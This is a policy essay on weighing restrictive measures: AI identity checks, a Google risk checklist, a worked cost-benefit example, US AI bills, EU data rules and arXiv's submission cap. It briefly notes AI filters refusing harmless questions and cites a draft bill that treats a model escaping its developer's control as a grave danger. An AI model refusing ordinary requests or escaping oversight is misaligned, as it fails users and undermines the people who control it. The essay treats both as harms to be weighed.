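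Anyone who carefully assessed Discord's age checks would have had to trace where a document went after a user appealed, and would have found passports in a system built for billing complaints. The assessment is best at catching this kind of mistake because it involves tracing where data goes. But the organisation writes its own assessment and need not publish it, so outsiders usually can't tell whether it was careful.

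The duty to assess also depends on whether personal data is processed. A publisher that bars the Internet Archive through robots.txt may erase part of the public record, but it need not assess that harm because it isn't processing anyone's data. The same is largely true of a filter that refuses a harmless question, such as one about giraffes. People who close a page when it asks for their passport leave little data for an assessor to examine.

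### A checklist from Google

Woodruff and colleagues at Google designed a tool for one kind of measure, systems that identify people. Between October 2021 and November 2022 they collected 37 real and invented products, drawing on cases such as the iris scans in refugee camps and a tool that identified homeless people by their faces. The four of them separately scored each product for risk and for whether a technology company should build it at all, then met to settle their differences. Most disagreements arose because they had different priorities or because someone had missed a risk, and a reviewer whose score stood out often changed it to a higher risk. A product manager working alone would probably miss more risks than these specialists did.

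The result is a list of 22 factors in five groups: the overall approach, desirable properties, recommended techniques, technical consequences and effects on society. Each factor contrasts a lower-risk choice with a higher-risk one. The reviewers ask which choice a product reflects, whether its designers could change it, and what the tradeoffs would be. Several factors apply to the identity checks that AI developers use.

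| Lower-risk choice | Higher-risk choice | A document check for chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals only the fact that the service needs | Reveals more | The photo shows everything printed on the document |
| Nobody can link one use to another | Links a legal identity to other activity | The developer could connect a name to conversations |
| Deletes data almost at once | Keeps a lasting record | Persona keeps OpenAI's identity images for up to a year |
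| A government checks its own documents | A private company does it | A private company does it |
| Watches particular people for particular reasons | Watches a broad population | Depends on whether the developer checks everyone |

Woodruff's group expects reviewers to consider the alternatives to a higher-risk product, then approve, change or cancel it. They think a full weighing of risks and benefits is worthwhile only where the benefit is compelling. Where it is minor, even a small risk seems unwarranted to them. They also want the organisations that issue and check credentials, rather than users, to bear as much of the burden of preventing fraud as possible. Another of their rules, which applies to appeals, is that a fallback method should be at least as secure as the main one, because thieves target the fallback, as in the Discord breach.

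The checklist's designers tried it in two live product reviews, collected comments from nine experts, revised it, and then used it in eight more reviews over about a year. Reviewers formed their own opinions before comparing them with the list. Experienced specialists rarely missed anything on it, but less experienced ones did. Issues that belonged to no particular department, often second-order effects, tended to become a low priority for everyone. These findings are useful evidence about where to look, but weaker evidence that the checklist protects people, because its designers judged it themselves, inside one company, and did not compare the finished products with others developed without it.

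It does not cover crawler blocks or refusals by AI models. It also gives no way to add up its 22 factors, so two reviewers could agree on every factor and still disagree about whether to launch.

### An invented identity check

An invented example shows why adding up the harms is difficult. Suppose an AI company has 10 million users, 100 of whom misuse its model. It can check every user's identity or check only the 50,000 accounts its software has flagged. Either check wrongly fails 1 percent of the honest people it covers. The company stores every ID it collects, and each year there is a 1 percent chance that thieves steal them all.

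| | Check everyone | Check flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers stopped | 50 | 40 |
| Honest people locked out | about 100,000 | about 500 |
| IDs exposed per year, on average | 100,000 | 500 |

Checking everyone stops ten more misusers, but it also locks out about 99,500 more people and exposes an average of 99,500 more IDs a year. For each extra misuser stopped, that is about 9,950 more people locked out and 9,950 more IDs exposed. In 99 years out of 100 no IDs leak, but in the other year 10 million do, so a company could have a clean record for decades even though its risk was not small.

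The narrow check does better in these figures because the flags are good. If the check stops half the misusers it reaches, then 80 of the 100 must be among the flagged accounts. If the flags were poor and caught only 20, the narrow check would stop ten people and checking everyone would stop 40 more, with about 2,490 lockouts for each additional person stopped instead of 9,950. A company that wants to check everyone should therefore explain how well both its flags and its check work.

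The harm also depends on how long the company keeps the IDs. If it spread the checks evenly over a year and deleted each ID after a week, it would hold about 192,000 at any time, and the average exposure would fall from 100,000 to about 1,900 a year, though just as many people would be locked out.

Comparing the benefit of stopping the ten extra misusers with the harm to other users requires a common unit, such as dollars. Suppose a lockout does $20 of harm and an exposed ID does $100. Checking everyone then does about $12 million more harm a year than checking flagged accounts, or $1.2 million for each extra misuser stopped. If each of the ten would otherwise have committed $50,000 of fraud, checking everyone prevents an extra $500,000 of damage, far less than the harm it adds.

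Now suppose that any of them might use the model to cause a disaster costing $1 billion. Checking everyone breaks even if each of them has about a one in 840 chance of doing so. If the chance is one in 100, the wider check prevents $100 million of expected damage for $12 million. If it is one in 10,000, the check prevents only $1 million for the same cost. Whether the check is worthwhile therefore depends on a probability that nobody can work out by counting past cases, and informed people could easily differ about it by a factor of 100.

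The estimate still has some value, and ignoring a small chance of disaster would be a mistake. But a big enough imagined disaster can justify almost any measure, so a company or government that relies on that argument should state the probability it assumes, give its reasons, and say what evidence would change its mind. Critics who think the measure is excessive should give an estimate too.

The probability should also cover only the ten people whom the flags missed and the wider check stopped. That leaves out anyone who managed to borrow or buy a document, as an organised group planning an attack probably could. Supporters of the wider check can answer that a capable model makes the most difference to amateurs, who may be less prepared. Whoever is right, a company worried mainly about one dangerous capability could ask for identity only from people who want to use it, roughly as Anthropic's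 verification programme for security work does. If 20,000 of the 10 million users applied, about 200 honest people would fail the check.

### What to put in the proposal

The example suggests what a proposal should contain, so that people outside the organisation can redo the calculation with their own values:

1. Evidence that the measure works, preferably from a trial, and not just evidence that the problem is serious. For an identity check, this would be how many banned users returned before and after it.
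2. The milder option that the organisation rejected, and why. A library that wants a login wall should be able to say what happened when it limited bulk downloads.
3. The people who would bear the cost, including those who never use the service.
4. The data that the measure collects, who will hold it, and when they will delete it.
5. A way to appeal that gets an answer from a person and doesn't require more sensitive data than the original check.
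6. Error rates, counted as a share of the honest people tested and broken down by group. A low overall rate can hide a heavy burden on one group.
7. An end date, after which the measure stops unless someone renews it on the evidence.

National identity systems show some of the harms a proposal should count. *Lessons from National Digital ID Systems for Privacy, Security, and Trust* (Larkin and DiResta, 2025) compares seven countries. Older people in Nigeria reported that the system blocked their phone numbers, and restoring them could require a long journey to an enrolment centre, which is especially hard for someone in poor health. In Japan, officials linked more than 7,400 people's ID numbers to the wrong health information. India's Supreme Court ruled that Aadhaar, the national ID, could not be compulsory, yet people need it for most banking and health care. A proposal that calls a check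 voluntary should therefore state what people lose by refusing.

Estonia offers a good model for the fourth item. Residents there can look up who has opened their personal data, when, and for what purpose. Larkin and DiResta found no other country among the seven as open. An AI company could offer the same lookup to users whose passports its vendor holds, which would help show who reads the records after the check.

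A person who runs a blog can't be expected to produce all this, but an address for complaints and a reminder to reconsider the block in six months would cover most of it. The full list suits governments and companies that affect millions of people, which usually have most of the information already. The risk of helping attackers is a fair reason to keep a detector's rules secret, but not to withhold its total errors for each group of honest users, which would help them very little. A site overwhelmed by crawlers has a better excuse because it has to act the same day, though it can still fill in the list once it is back online.

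### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Congress's three serious bills on the most advanced AI models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates models and can block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and, like Schiff's bill, relies on independent organisations to test models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties.

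All three do fairly well on evidence, at least about the danger, because a block would follow an evaluation of the model. The sponsors have also considered who would bear the burden. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original FRONTIER Act scaled its duties to the size of the developer, so that small companies would not face the same requirements as the largest.

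They have said less about the people who use the models. When the SAFE AI Act's sponsors published their outline in November, Rep. Sara Jacobs's office promised "strong government oversight and due process", civil penalties, and a targeted emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Neither that release nor Hashim and colleagues' comparison mentions customers who depend on a model that the government stops. Such customers lost access in June 2026, although the order applied only to foreign nationals. Letting the developer contest an order would not necessarily help a hospital that had built its records system on the model.

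The harm a block does depends heavily on its timing. A refusal before release delays something that nobody relies on yet, so the MONITOR Act's approval system would probably do users less sudden harm than a halt after release. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the power to issue emergency orders, the part most likely to cut people off, would begin almost immediately. The bill's sponsors were still asking for comments in November, and could add rules for existing customers, such as a short period to move their work elsewhere when the danger allows it.

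Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make milder orders possible by requiring developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). A regulator who knows that a developer can slow or limit a model has less reason to order it switched off for everyone.

Anthropic has proposed a stricter test for the government to meet. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the company's confidential draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.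 This rule would protect lawful users from an order based on a minor finding. Anthropic, which lost sales in June, has an obvious interest in it.

The same rule could also prevent a reasonable order. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. In the invented example, a one in 100 chance of a $1 billion disaster justifies spending up to $10 million on prevention, but few people would call the disaster imminent. A regulator could use a lower threshold for mild measures, such as limiting who can use one capability, and keep the high threshold for switching a model off.

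An emergency order should have an expiry date, because officials who must renew it have to look at the evidence again. Lawmakers have already proposed a time limit in another AI measure. A draft that Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte put forward in June would have overridden state AI laws, but only for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws.

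The bill against stealth bots probably needs the list most. Until the bill defines a burden on a site's "commercial operation", nobody can estimate how many harmless programs the ban would catch.

### The European rules

European law already requires more of the items on the list, mostly where personal data is involved. The GDPR's impact assessment covers necessity and risk. The GDPR also forbids organisations to keep personal data longer than they need it, and requires them to tell people how long they will keep it, or at least how they will decide. A European user could reasonably ask Anthropic for the retention period that its help page on identity checks leaves out.

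Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people can usually demand that a human review a decision made by a machine alone if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. It is unclear whether losing access to an AI model counts. A student could probably switch to another company's model, but a developer whose business depends on a particular one has a much better argument that the loss is significant. OpenAI's staff will not override a failed organisation check, so a court may eventually have to decide whether Article 22 applies.

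The EU's AI Act also requires public bodies and some private companies that use high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights. They have to say who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, and how people can complain. But the Act's list of high-risk biometric systems leaves out software that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, such as the face match in an ordinary identity check. The step that wrongly rejects people will therefore often fall outside this assessment.

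Neither law requires a company to publish how often its bot detector or identity check wrongly flags honest people. Neither sets an end date for private measures, though the AI Act does require the European Commission to review parts of the law every few years, including the list of systems whose output needs marking. Companies could publish their error rates voluntarily, and regulators who read an impact assessment could ask for them.

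### Judging a measure by its result

Advance estimates will sometimes be wrong, so someone has to check the result. Woodruff's team warns that launching a product and improving it later works badly for identity systems, because nobody can recall leaked data. The approach is more reasonable for a measure that an organisation can withdraw. arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post papers, adopted such a measure on 1 October 2026.

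Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced that arXiv would limit each person to two submissions a month. AI tools had made papers much quicker to write, and monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. The latest batch produced almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators. Boboris called the limit a stopgap while arXiv improved its moderation and worked out what to expect of authors who use AI.

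The announcement covers several items on the list. It gives figures for the problem, explains the purpose and presents the measure as temporary. But the limit burdens everyone, including researchers who don't use AI. Avasthi (2026) complains that rejected papers count towards the limit and that the pace of published science now depends on how much time volunteers have, though Avasthi accepts that the pressure on volunteers is real. A productive researcher with three sound results still has to hold one back. A more accurate test for AI-written papers would not help, because the limit applies whether or not AI wrote them.

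In October, submissions rose to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The rise alone doesn't show that the cap failed, since submissions might have risen even more without it. As a rough comparison, submissions had grown by about 2.8 percent a month over the previous two years, and at that rate October would have brought about 41,500. October had 22 weekdays, the same as the month before, so the calendar doesn't explain the rise. The cap did not visibly reduce the total, although growth may have been speeding up, in which case October's total without the cap would have been higher than 41,500.

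The blogger telescoper (2026) had predicted one reason the day after the announcement. The limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so a large group can have different members submit. It also can't limit growth that comes from more people submitting one or two papers each. If 2,000 people had each been submitting four papers a month, for example, the cap could have removed at most 4,000 papers a month, and fewer if their coauthors took over.

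One month is too short to settle the matter, and the total may be the wrong measure. ArXiv adopted the cap to relieve its moderators, so it should look at the number of support tickets, the wait before a paper appears, and how many people reached the limit. If tickets fell while submissions rose, the cap may be working. If neither tickets nor submissions fell, researchers are holding back papers without any benefit to moderators, and arXiv should change or drop the cap. Deciding now which figures would lead arXiv to keep, change or drop the cap would make it harder to keep a stopgap simply because it is already there.

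A narrower measure already exists. Anthony Ha reported in May that arXiv would ban authors who submit certain unchecked AI output, such as incorrect references, on the first offence. A moderator has to flag the paper, a section chair has to confirm the evidence, and the author can appeal. The ban falls on people who have done something wrong, but enforcing it takes time that moderators lack. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) quotes doubts about whether arXiv can enforce it on so many papers. A cap takes moderators almost no time because it makes researchers wait instead. An organisation that compares a broad measure with a narrow one should therefore count the time it saves itself separately from the harm prevented, or the broad measure will look better than it is.
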